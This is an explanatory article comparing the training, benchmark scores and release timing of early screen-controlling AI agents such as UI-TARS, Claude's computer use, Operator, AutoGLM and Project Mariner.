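The model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of in pixels. For example, if it outputs (235, 512) for a 1920 by 1080 screen, the software divides each number by 1,000, then multiplies the first by the screen's width and the second by its height, which gives a click at (451, 553). The same output would work on a screen with a different resolution. A Python tool called PyAutoGUI then performs the click, according to *Training for Computer Use*.

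UI-TARS uses a common set of actions on every device, so a click on a computer and a tap on a phone are the same command. The model can also drag, scroll, type, wait, declare the task finished or call the user for help, such as with a login. A few actions work on only one kind of device, such as keyboard shortcuts on a desktop and a long press on a phone.

Sharing actions across devices let ByteDance use training data from one device to help with another. The public collections it drew on had 145,000 recorded phone tasks and 6,400 web tasks, but no desktop tasks. ByteDance therefore had people record their own tasks on PCs. These tasks took 14.9 steps on average.

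### How it learned to reason and recover from mistakes

A recording shows what a person clicked but not why. Qin and colleagues first showed a model each recorded action and had it write a thought that could have led to that action. Such a thought may fit the click without being a good reason for it, so they also had an early version of UI-TARS write thoughts without seeing the recorded action, and kept the ones that led to the correct action. They also added about six million illustrated tutorials for general knowledge of software.

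The written thoughts helped most with unfamiliar tasks. The 7B model did slightly worse with thoughts than without them on three tests that resembled its training data, when it had only one try at each step. But thoughts clearly improved its results on AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark for which it had no training data.

ByteDance also trained UI-TARS on the model's own attempts at tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs. Simple rules, a second model and human reviewers removed the poor attempts. Each new version of the model produced the next batch.

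People also corrected some of the failed runs. They marked the first wrong action and supplied the right one, then supplied the next step to take if the mistake had already happened. For example, if the model closed a page instead of bookmarking it, the next step was to reopen the page. The model would not have learned how to recover from mistakes from recordings of people doing everything correctly.

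The last stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used the wrong actions as well as the corrections. It gives each action a score, r for the mistake and r′ for the correction, and models the probability of preferring the correction as:

exp(r′) / (exp(r) + exp(r′))

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for the correction gives about 73%. An action's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to choose it since this stage began. Training therefore makes the corrected click more likely and the mistaken click less likely. With a limit of 15 steps per task, this stage raised the 72B model's OSWorld score from 18.8% to 22.7%, or about 14 more tasks.

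### The scores against Claude

In the model names below, "SFT" marks the version before the last training stage and "DPO" the version after it. On OSWorld, UI-TARS and Claude worked only from screenshots.

| System | OSWorld, 15 steps | OSWorld, 50 steps | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.7% | 24.6% | Not given |
| UI-TARS-72B-SFT | 18.8% | Not given | 46.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 18.7% | Not given | Not given |
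| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 17.7% | Not given | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | 22.0% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o with a separate grounding model, Aria-UI | 15.2% | Not given | 44.8% |

At 15 steps, the largest UI-TARS model completed about 29 more of the 369 tasks than Claude. Its score is well above 18.5%, the upper bound of Claude's confidence interval, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 7B model's lead over Claude is less certain.

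At 50 steps, the difference was only about ten tasks, which could easily be chance. Anthropic had improved Claude's prompt for that run, which may have narrowed the gap. The safest conclusion is that UI-TARS matched Claude at 50 steps. Two days later, OpenAI reported a higher score than either, 38.1%, for the model behind Operator.

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps. UI-TARS completed about 54 of them, two more than GPT-4o with Aria-UI. It also completed far more than Claude, but Anthropic had launched Claude's computer use for desktops, not phones. The AndroidWorld score came from the SFT version of UI-TARS and the best OSWorld scores came from the DPO version, so no single version achieved both headline results.

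### How far to trust the tests

ByteDance tested UI-TARS itself, as Anthropic had done with Claude. It averaged its OSWorld scores over three runs, which reduces the effect of luck.

One of ByteDance's scoring rules may have raised UI-TARS's OSWorld score. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by reporting that they are. ByteDance counted calling for the user or running out of steps as such a report, so UI-TARS could pass an impossible task without recognising that it was impossible. Qin and colleagues don't say how many successes came this way. The rule would matter more with a 15-step limit, because more runs end unfinished, so it could explain part of UI-TARS's larger lead there.

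Some of the paper's other comparisons are weak evidence. On GUI Odyssey, a set of phone tasks, the 72B model chose the right next step 88.6% of the time and Claude 3.1%. But ByteDance had trained UI-TARS on data from the same collection, and the paper gives Claude a score of zero for locating items on the screen. Claude could operate a desktop, so it should have located some of them, and the test set-up probably did not suit it. On part of another phone test, AndroidControl, the paper reports identical results for Claude and GPT-4o on all three measures.

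ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of clicking accuracy in professional software, looks fairer. UI-TARS-72B found 38.1% of the targets and Claude found 17.1%. ByteDance Seed's model page links to the benchmark's public leaderboard, which lists the same 38.1%. Because the figures match, the leaderboard may be repeating ByteDance's result rather than reporting an independent test.

UI-TARS might have disappointed people in daily use. On the same benchmark, it found 50.9% of the text targets but only 17.5% of the icons, so someone using design or engineering software could expect it to miss often. It also failed about three quarters of the OSWorld tasks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that models of this kind often fall short in practice.

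The UI-TARS paper reports no tests of prompt injection or harmful mistakes. UI-TARS could hand control to the user for a login, but the paper describes nothing like the second model that OpenAI used to watch for attacks on Operator. UI-TARS had matched Claude on task scores, but there was no comparable evidence about its safety.

### What open weights add to a release

One could object that ByteDance had released files rather than a product. People who downloaded them had to find a suitable computer, install the software and fix problems themselves, while OpenAI's customers only had to pay and open a web page.

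This is a good reason not to call UI-TARS a consumer launch, but developers could do more with it than with Anthropic's beta. They could retrain it, build it into a product without paying for each use, keep their screenshots on their own machines, and redistribute the model without ByteDance's permission. The security company Protect AI's listing of one such copy, *DevQuasar / bytedance-research.UI-TARS-72B-DPO-GGUF*, shows that an outsider had uploaded converted files by 23 January. OpenRouter's *UI-TARS 72B* (2025) shows that another company hosted the 72B model free of charge from 26 March, so people could use it without owning special hardware.

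Open weights also make claims about a model's ability easier to check. Outsiders can no longer test the October 2024 version of Claude through Anthropic's API, but anyone with the UI-TARS files can still run them, whatever ByteDance does. However, ByteDance cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, or stop someone from misusing them.

CogAgent's files had been public since December 2023, but UI-TARS has the stronger claim to have caught up with Claude because ByteDance tested it on complete tasks in a live desktop.

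ByteDance came closer to a consumer product on 12 June 2025, when it added free remote control of a computer or browser to the desktop application, with no set-up required. This was almost five months after Operator's launch, and ByteDance later withdrew the feature.

### UI-TARS-1.5 and UI-TARS-2

ByteDance became less open as its models improved. On 17 April 2025, ByteDance Seed (2025) announced the "release and open-source availability" of UI-TARS-1.5, which could also play games. But people could download only a 7B version, which Voxel51's *ByteDance-Seed/UI-TARS-1.5-7B* lists under the same Apache 2.0 licence. Researchers who wanted the best model had to email ByteDance to ask for early access.

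The download page for ByteDance's *UI-TARS-1.5-7B* lists OSWorld scores of 27.5% for the 7B version and 42.5% for the full model. The table doesn't give step budgets, so it is hard to say how much either had improved on the 72B model's 24.6% from January. Still, the new 7B model scored slightly higher with about a tenth as many parameters, so people could get similar results on much cheaper hardware.

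On 4 September, Qin and colleagues announced UI-TARS-2 on their project page. It combined screen control with games, coding and other tools. The announcement directed readers to a technical report and demonstrations, but not to model files. A copy of the desktop application's page from 9 September still linked to UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the model to download.

| Date | Model | What anyone could download |
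|---|---|---|
| 21–22 January 2025 | UI-TARS | All three sizes: 2B, 7B and 72B |
| 17 April 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | The 7B version, but not the best model |
| 4 September 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | No model files in the announcement |

ByteDance's software also moved away from relying only on the screen. Agent TARS, a related tool that reached beta in June 2025, could control a browser using an image of the page, the page's structure or both. The January model remains the clearest support for the view that ByteDance had caught up, because it worked from screenshots alone and people could download its best-scoring version.

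## How the order changes with what counts as a release and as screen control

Four of the five companies were each first by a different measure. Anthropic was the first of the five to let any developer use a screen-controlling agent, and Zhipu was the first to offer one that needed no programming. ByteDance's launch was the first of the five companies' launches to include open weights, and OpenAI was the first large American lab to sell such an agent to consumers. Google was not first by any of these measures, and it trailed Anthropic by between seven weeks and almost a year, depending on the measure.

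AutoGLM came out 3 days after Anthropic's launch on 22 October 2024, Project Mariner after 50 days, UI-TARS after 91, Operator after 93 and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use after 350. These were different kinds of release. At launch, Mariner was available to a few chosen testers, while any ChatGPT Pro subscriber in the United States could use Operator.

### The ranking by criterion

The second column of the table includes systems from before October 2024. The last two columns cover only the six launches from October 2024 to October 2025.

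| Criterion | Earliest known example | First of the six launches | Days after Anthropic's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in public | A browser agent built on GPT-3, mid-2021 | Claude | 0 |
| Open to any developer | Natbot, by September 2022 | Claude | 0 |
| Open to anyone and usable without code | HyperWrite's agent, August 2023 | AutoGLM's browser plug-in | 3 |
| Paid consumer product from a large US lab | Operator, January 2025 | Operator | 93 |
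| Open weights | CogAgent, December 2023 | UI-TARS | 91 |
| Control of a whole desktop | Self-Operating Computer, November 2023 | Claude | 0 |
| Control of a phone | AppAgent, December 2023 | AutoGLM's Android version, by invitation | 3 |

Start-ups and researchers come first in every row except the one limited to large US labs. Someone may still find an older system, which would make a date in the second column earlier. Adept's ACT-1 doesn't come first in any row, because the GPT-3 agent appeared a year earlier and the public never got to use ACT-1.

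UI-TARS came out only two days before Operator, and some sources reverse the order. People could already download UI-TARS by 22 January, but Zhang Xinyue's *ByteDance and OpenAI Race to Develop AI Agents* (2025) says that ByteDance launched it "on Sunday", meaning 26 January. OpenAI's own announcement gives 23 January as the date American subscribers got access to Operator, and is a better source than Wikiwand's *OpenAI Operator*, which gives 1 February.

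### Why Google was 50 days behind, or 350

Google gave Project Mariner to trusted testers on day 50. If a release has to be open to developers, Google's date becomes 7 October 2025, day 350, when it put Gemini 2.5 Computer Use into public preview. Google DeepMind had said earlier that year that the feature was coming, but that announcement did not give developers access.

The 350-day gap is a fair comparison, since Anthropic and Google were both offering an unfinished tool to developers in general. The 50-day gap compares Google's private trial with Anthropic's public beta, but Anthropic had run a private trial with six companies before 22 October. If private trials count, Google was more than 50 days behind, though Anthropic hasn't said when its trial began.

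The order changes again for paying subscribers. This table gives the days after Anthropic's launch for the three American companies:

| Company | First known outside trial | Developers | Paying subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before day 0 | 0 | 308 |
| OpenAI | Before day 93 | 140, selected customers only | 93 |
| Google | 50 | 350 | 210 |

Anthropic was the first to release an agent to developers but the last to release one to subscribers, on day 308. Counting that date as a release favors Anthropic, because the pilot that began then had only 1,000 places, whereas anyone in the United States who paid for Google's subscription could use Mariner from day 210.

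Even a release for developers may be open to other people. Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use for programmers, but VentureBeat reported that users could try it on Browserbase's website and compare it with OpenAI's or Anthropic's model, so they didn't need to write a program to see what it did.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A sensible minimum for a release is that an outsider can give the agent a task and have it try. Claude meets this standard even though it failed most of its OSWorld tasks, and so does UI-TARS, even though its largest version needed expensive hardware. The Jarvis extension that Google leaked on day 15 does not, because the people who installed it could not use it, according to Gizmodo. If a release only had to be downloadable, Google's date would move from day 50 to day 15, which would be strange.

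Project Mariner's testers could give it tasks, so it meets the minimum that Jarvis did not. But Google chose the testers, and everyone else had to wait. Counting such trials as releases would do little to support the case that Google was first, because MultiOn's trial began almost two years earlier.

AutoGLM's browser plug-in was open to all from day 3, but its phone agent was not until day 302. If a release must be open to all, Zhipu's phone agent counts as released 299 days later, which puts it behind UI-TARS. Requiring developer access moves Google's date later by almost exactly as much.

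Agents that read page structure raise a different problem, since the dispute is about whether they control a screen at all. The first agent that people could use without programming depends on what it is allowed to read:

- If page code alone is enough, it was HyperWrite's agent, in August 2023.
- If the agent must see an image of the screen but may read page code as well, it was Rabbit's LAM playground, on 1 October 2024.
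- If the agent must work from the image alone, it was Operator, on 23 January 2025, unless AutoGLM's plug-in also worked that way.

The image-only rule hurts Zhipu the most, because Zhipu could lose its lead both on phones and among agents that need no code. Anthropic keeps its position among the five because Claude worked from screenshots.

The most reasonable rule seems to be that an agent must receive an image of the screen but may also read the page's code. An agent that never receives an image isn't reading the screen in any ordinary sense. Reading the code is very different from using an API, because it requires no help from the website's owner. Anthropic later let Claude read page structure to make its clicks more reliable, and it would be odd if that improvement disqualified Claude. AutoGLM's plug-in is still a doubtful case, because Zhipu trained some of its browser models on text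 alone.

### How the AI Agent Index handled these cases

The two editions of the AI Agent Index come closest to an outside standard for what counts as a release, although they were compiled to document agents' features and safety, not to decide who was first.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) lists 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, mostly ones that developers had deployed as products or published as open source. The only exceptions were systems that leading companies had announced but not yet deployed, such as Google's Project Mariner. The index does not count Mariner as released. Its entry gives the deployment date as "Not deployed" and notes that the waitlist for testers opened on 11 December.

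Casper and colleagues also excluded standalone language models, but their AI Agent Index includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it classes as a language model. They may have counted it as a system because of the demonstration code that Anthropic published.

The rules for the second edition were stricter. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, began with 95 candidates and kept 30. Each agent had to meet these conditions, among others:

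- **Public availability:** it had to be a product the public could use, which ruled out internal tools and "limited pre-releases".
- **Deployability:** it had to work with minimal configuration, for people with no software engineering expertise.
- **General purpose:** it had to handle tasks of many kinds, not just one specialised field.

Anthropic's 2024 beta would fail the deployability rule because it was a tool for developers. AutoGLM's plug-in would then be the earliest of the five companies' agents that might qualify, if its selected functions were general enough.

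Staufer and colleagues considered Mariner but did not include it among the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. They may have excluded it under their rule against limited pre-releases, since Google was still calling Mariner an early research prototype after starting to charge for it. For ByteDance, the index lists the UI-TARS-desktop application rather than the model.

Operator is in neither edition of the AI Agent Index. It came out 23 days after the first edition's cutoff, and OpenAI shut it down on 31 August 2025, according to Wikiwand, four months before the second. The index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry starts with that product's release on 17 July 2025, and its *Gemini* entry dates the app's agent mode to May 2025. Someone who took these as the companies' first launches would think that Google's customers got an agent before OpenAI's did, but Operator was on sale four months before Mariner.

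The AI Agent Index's dates are also too imprecise to settle the order. Staufer and colleagues aimed to record each agent's first release and latest update to the nearest month, which leaves Anthropic tied with Zhipu in October 2024 and ByteDance tied with OpenAI in January 2025. Some entries give a day, but it can be wrong, as in the AutoGLM entry. The *Mobile-Agent* entry dates Alibaba's phone agent to 10 March 2024, although its researchers had released it in January. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

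Staufer and colleagues list an initial release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 24 February 2025 and a general release on 22 May 2025. If every entry listed trials and public releases separately, readers could compare products at the same stage.

### Which criterion suits which question

If a release counts only once customers can pay for it, Anthropic was the first of the five known to sell screen control, because it charged developers for Claude's computer use from the day it launched. OpenAI was the first of the five to sell it as a consumer product. Rabbit's customers already had LAM playground, so neither company was first in the industry.

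An agent counts as publicly available if an ordinary person could use it without an invitation or programming. Zhipu was the first of the five companies by this measure, and HyperWrite was earlier still if working from a page's code counts as screen control. Operator also qualifies, though most people could not easily afford its $200 monthly price.

Published code and model files are better evidence of technical priority than launch dates, because outsiders can check what the system does. By that standard, Self-Operating Computer, released in November 2023, has a strong claim to be the first to control a desktop from screenshots. CogAgent, a model trained for this purpose, followed in December, though its tests were easier than operating a live computer. Zhipu helped develop CogAgent, so the company has a better claim to technical priority than AutoGLM's launch date suggests.

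## How close the systems were in ability, and whether later ones copied earlier ones

Five of the six launches fell within about three months, but probably not because the companies were equally advanced or because the later ones hurried to copy Anthropic. At its release, OpenAI's model was probably better than the October 2024 version of Claude, with ByteDance's UI-TARS somewhere between them. Zhipu, OpenAI and Google had all started work before Anthropic's launch, so they did not get the idea from it, though it may have affected when they released their agents.

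### The step budget behind OpenAI's 38.1%

At launch, the model behind Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld, while Claude scored 22.0% with 50 steps per task. OpenAI's default limit was 200 steps, according to its *CUA eval extra information* (2025). OpenAI's launch page included a chart of scores at different step limits, but the main results table gave only the two percentages.

A table that ByteDance published with UI-TARS-1.5 also labels the 38.1% as a 200-step score. It gives OpenAI's model 36.4% at 100 steps.

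XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains the OSWorld benchmark, made the most closely matched comparison. In July 2025 it released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, and ran several companies' agents on it under the same conditions. *OpenCUA* (2025), a paper by some of the same researchers, lists the scores.

| Who reported the score | System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
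|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | 22.0% | – | – |
| ByteDance | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.7% | 24.6% | – | – |
| OpenAI (200 steps) and ByteDance (100 steps) | OpenAI's CUA | – | – | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| *OpenCUA*, on OSWorld-Verified | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.1% | – |
| *OpenCUA*, on OSWorld-Verified | OpenAI's CUA | 26.0% | 31.3% | 31.4% | – |

When both were limited to 15 steps, OpenAI's model scored two percentage points higher than UI-TARS, a difference of about seven tasks that could easily be chance. At 50 steps, it scored 5.5 points higher, or about 20 tasks. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 added 5.3 points to the OpenAI model's score, so the step limit mattered about as much as the choice between the two models. Comparing OpenAI's 38.1% with the 22.7% that UI-TARS scored in 15 steps wrongly suggests that OpenAI's model could do two-thirds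 more tasks.

Raising the limit further, from 50 to 100 steps, made little difference. OpenAI's model gained only 0.1 points, and a later Claude model, Claude 4 Sonnet, fell from 43.9% to 41.5%. *OpenCUA* attributes this to most tasks taking fewer than 50 actions and to agents often wasting the extra steps repeating a mistake. The 200-step limit therefore probably explains only a small part of OpenAI's lead over Claude's 50-step score, though comparisons with 15-step scores are much more misleading.

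In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) worked out the shortest way for a person to do each task. The average ranged from 2.8 actions in the image editor GIMP to 13.2 in spreadsheets, so 15 steps are enough for a typical task if the agent makes few mistakes. A limit of 50 also gives it time to recover from mistakes. Even the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

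### Why OpenAI's score fell in the rerun

At 100 steps, OpenAI's model scored five points lower in the rerun than in ByteDance's table. At 50 steps, UI-TARS scored 25.8% in the rerun, slightly above the 24.6% ByteDance reported. Abhyankar and colleagues also list a public leaderboard entry of 23.7%, so both scores are close to ByteDance's own figure.

OpenAI helped its model by adding advice to each OSWorld task, such as to copy and paste text instead of retyping it, and by telling the model how to report that a task was impossible. It also moved the dock, the bar of application icons, to the right side of the screen and found that this slightly improved performance.

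The benchmark had changed too. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixing about 300 problems, including websites that blocked agents and ambiguous instructions. For example, a request to double-space two paragraphs left unclear what to do with the empty line between them. XLANG Lab also says, without naming them, that some testers had altered tasks to get higher scores.

The rerun may also understate what OpenAI's model could do. ByteDance had published its model, but XLANG Lab had to write its own software to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, basing it on the companies' examples and an earlier research project.

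*OpenCUA* has no score for the October 2024 version of Claude. The nearest comparison at 50 steps is between the 22.0% Anthropic reported for it and the 31.3% OpenAI's agent scored in the rerun. The scores come from different versions of the benchmark, but they suggest, as a rough estimate, that OpenAI led by about nine points, not the 16 in its announcement.

### Why AutoGLM and Project Mariner can't be ranked with them

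Zhipu and Google did not publish OSWorld scores at launch. AutoGLM's 55.2% on VAB-WebArena-Lite is not directly comparable to the 58.1% that OpenAI's model scored on WebArena, because Zhipu used only a subset of WebArena's tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained AutoGLM in the environments where they tested it.

OpenAI wrote tips for each WebArena website. For example, it told its model that the online shop had been operating since 2022, so a report on the shop's whole history should start on 1 January of that year. An agent without this tip might choose the wrong dates and fail, even if it could operate the page well.

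Project Mariner scored 83.5% on the WebVoyager benchmark, and OpenAI's model scored 87.0%. But WebVoyager uses live websites, which change, so OpenAI removed 35 tasks that no longer worked and warned that scores from different times "may not be directly comparable". The 3.5-point gap is therefore too small to rank the two agents.

WebVoyager is also too easy to show much about how well an agent can use a website. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a simple agent that only searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

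Zhipu's paper includes one direct comparison with Claude, on AndroidLab's phone tasks. AutoGLM completed 36.2% of the 138 tasks, GPT-4o 31.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.0%, so AutoGLM led Claude by about ten tasks. Zhipu ran the test itself, and it is unclear whether the company used the October version of Claude or the one before. Claude was at a disadvantage on a phone because Anthropic had launched computer use for desktops.

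### What outside testers found

*OSUniverse* (2025) is the most useful independent test of Anthropic's launch model because it ran the October 2024 version of Claude and the March 2025 developer version of OpenAI's model with the same step limits. The tasks had five levels of difficulty.

| Level | OpenAI's model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 53.4% |
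| 3 | 75.0% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 21.9% |
| 5 (hardest) | 9.1% | 0% |
| Overall | 47.8% | 28.4% |

OpenAI's lead is large, but its run cost about $124, compared with $73 for Claude's, and took about twice as long. The scores are from each agent's best run. The surrounding software also affected the result. The same Claude model scored 23.4% when the testers ran it through a different program.

Xue and colleagues found OpenAI ahead on websites too. They gave six agents 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, started each agent on the right site and told it not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every attempt. Operator came first, completing 61% of the tasks, well below its 87% on WebVoyager. The October version of Claude did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent that researchers had released in early 2024.

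Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use later scored just over 70% on the same benchmark. By October 2025, Google had probably caught up with Operator at using websites, but the score doesn't show how good Mariner was at launch.

A third test found almost no difference between Claude and Operator. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set their own tasks. Two agents attempted each task on identical virtual computers, and the user judged the results before learning which agent was which. Users judged 35.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts correct, and 37.4% of Operator's. With about 400 to 500 votes for each agent, a gap of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance.

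The users also chose the agent they preferred. Wang and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, and gave Operator 1064 and Claude 1023. In this system, the chance that a user prefers the higher-rated agent depends only on the difference in rating, which here is 41 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−41/400)) ≈ 0.56

Operator would therefore beat Claude in about 56% of contests, leaving ties aside. This small advantage is hard to reconcile with the results in *OSUniverse*. The difference may come from the tasks, since ordinary users' requests differ from the tasks benchmark designers write and are often vague or open-ended.

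UI-TARS-1.5, ByteDance's model from April 2025, did better than Operator in the same test, with a correct rate of 49.9%. This result doesn't show how good ByteDance's January model was. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher when Wang and colleagues counted only tasks similar to OSWorld's, so OSWorld scores may make ByteDance's models look somewhat better than most users would find them.

The downloadable version of UI-TARS-1.5 was much weaker. In *SCUBA* (2025), a test of work in Salesforce, the 7B version completed 5% to 13% of the tasks, depending on the set-up, while OpenAI's model completed 26% to 31%.

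OpenAI's model was probably better overall than Anthropic's launch model, but the gap depends heavily on the task. None of these tests included both the October version of Claude and the January version of UI-TARS, so the only evidence for ByteDance's lead over Claude is still the companies' own scores. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested AutoGLM or Mariner. All the tests took place in 2025, so they can't show which company had the best agent in October 2024.

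By late 2026, the best American and Chinese models were about level on OSWorld-Verified, and well above the human score of about 72%. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% for Alibaba's model, and the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives XLANG Lab's score of 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both with 100 steps. American models still led on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 67.1% and the best Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Max, 46.9%. These scores count partly completed tasks, and the agents could use only the screen. When the models could also write code, the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model shrank from 20 points to 11.

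### Evidence that the projects began separately

The AutoGLM team says it started from scratch in April 2023, eighteen months before the launch. The earliest versions could perform only basic actions, such as tapping and swiping, and often got lost or stuck in a loop. The team spent nearly a year working through possible failures.

This is the team's own account, written at the end of 2025, but earlier evidence supports it. Zhipu's researchers had helped publish CogAgent in December 2023. The demonstration booked for 23 October 2024 means AutoGLM was working no later than about a day after Anthropic's launch. Zhipu could hardly have done all the training and testing described in the AutoGLM paper in the six days between that launch and the paper's release.

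The evidence for OpenAI and Google comes from press reports. OpenAI's project had been in the news since February 2024, and The Information revealed Google's in the week of Anthropic's launch. The reports relied on unnamed sources, but both companies later released agents that matched the descriptions.

The evidence that work began before Anthropic's launch is weakest for ByteDance. No known press report or dated demonstration shows that it did, and UI-TARS came out three months after the launch. But by the time UI-TARS was released, ByteDance had collected its own recordings of desktop tasks and put the model through several rounds of training. A large company might do all this in three months, but it seems more likely that ByteDance had started earlier.

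### What the others could have taken from Anthropic

*Training for Computer Use* says that Anthropic's announcement "set off the current wave" and that OpenAI "responded" with Operator. The launches did happen in that order, but the order alone doesn't show influence. The same reasoning would also make Anthropic's announcement a response to OpenAI, whose project had been public knowledge for eight months by then.

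The later companies had certainly read Anthropic's results. OpenAI plotted Claude's scores on its launch chart, and Qin and colleagues cite them in the first paragraph of their UI-TARS paper. ByteDance also reported its own scores at 15 and 50 steps, the same limits Anthropic had used. Claude was the system to beat, and Anthropic probably influenced how ByteDance presented its results. But companies routinely compare a new model with the best published scores, whether or not they have copied anything from the system that achieved them.

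XLANG Lab publicly released OSWorld, the benchmark the companies shared, in April 2024, six months before Anthropic's launch. Any company that wanted a good score had to build a model that could operate the same applications with a mouse and keyboard, so companies working separately could end up with similar systems.

They also drew on the same published research. Qin and colleagues credit two earlier projects, including CogAgent, with the shift to agents that work only from screenshots. They cite work by Anthropic and four other sources for the shift to a single model that does the whole job. They built UI-TARS on a model from Alibaba.

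In one case of parallel discovery, Liu and colleagues were developing their grounding model while another research group worked on a similar one, which they cite as "concurrent work".

Anthropic said little in its announcement about how it had trained Claude, so the announcement would not have been much help to anyone trying to copy its method. Anyone could see that Claude looked at screenshots and returned coordinates, but Self-Operating Computer had worked in much the same way since November 2023. The later systems also differ in design, for instance in whether one model does both planning and grounding.

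A more direct way to copy would have been to train a new model on Claude's output. *OpenCUA* openly did something like this in 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the reasoning that accompanied people's recorded actions. There is no public evidence that Zhipu, Google, OpenAI or ByteDance used the October 2024 version of Claude this way.

### Whether Anthropic's launch changed the others' dates

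A company that has spent eighteen months building an agent could announce it a few weeks earlier than planned because Anthropic launched first. It would be reacting to Anthropic, but not copying it, because the agent would already exist.

Zhipu had only three days to react. It opened selected browser functions to the public and limited the phone agent to invited testers, which would be consistent with launching early. But a cautious company might have done the same on a date it had chosen months before, so the timing alone can't show whether Zhipu brought its launch forward.

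Google is the least likely to have changed its plans. In the week of Anthropic's launch, it was already planning a December preview to coincide with the next Gemini model, and it kept to that month.

Three weeks after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI's leaders told staff about the January release of Operator. That would have been enough time to change the schedule in response. But people at OpenAI said the risk of prompt injection had held Operator back. If so, Anthropic's launch may have pressed OpenAI to release it sooner while safety concerns delayed it.

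ByteDance may have been watching OpenAI more closely than Anthropic. It published UI-TARS two days before Operator came out, and OpenAI's plan for a January launch had been in the news since November. None of the four companies has published an internal schedule from before 22 October 2024, which would show whether any of these dates moved because of Anthropic.
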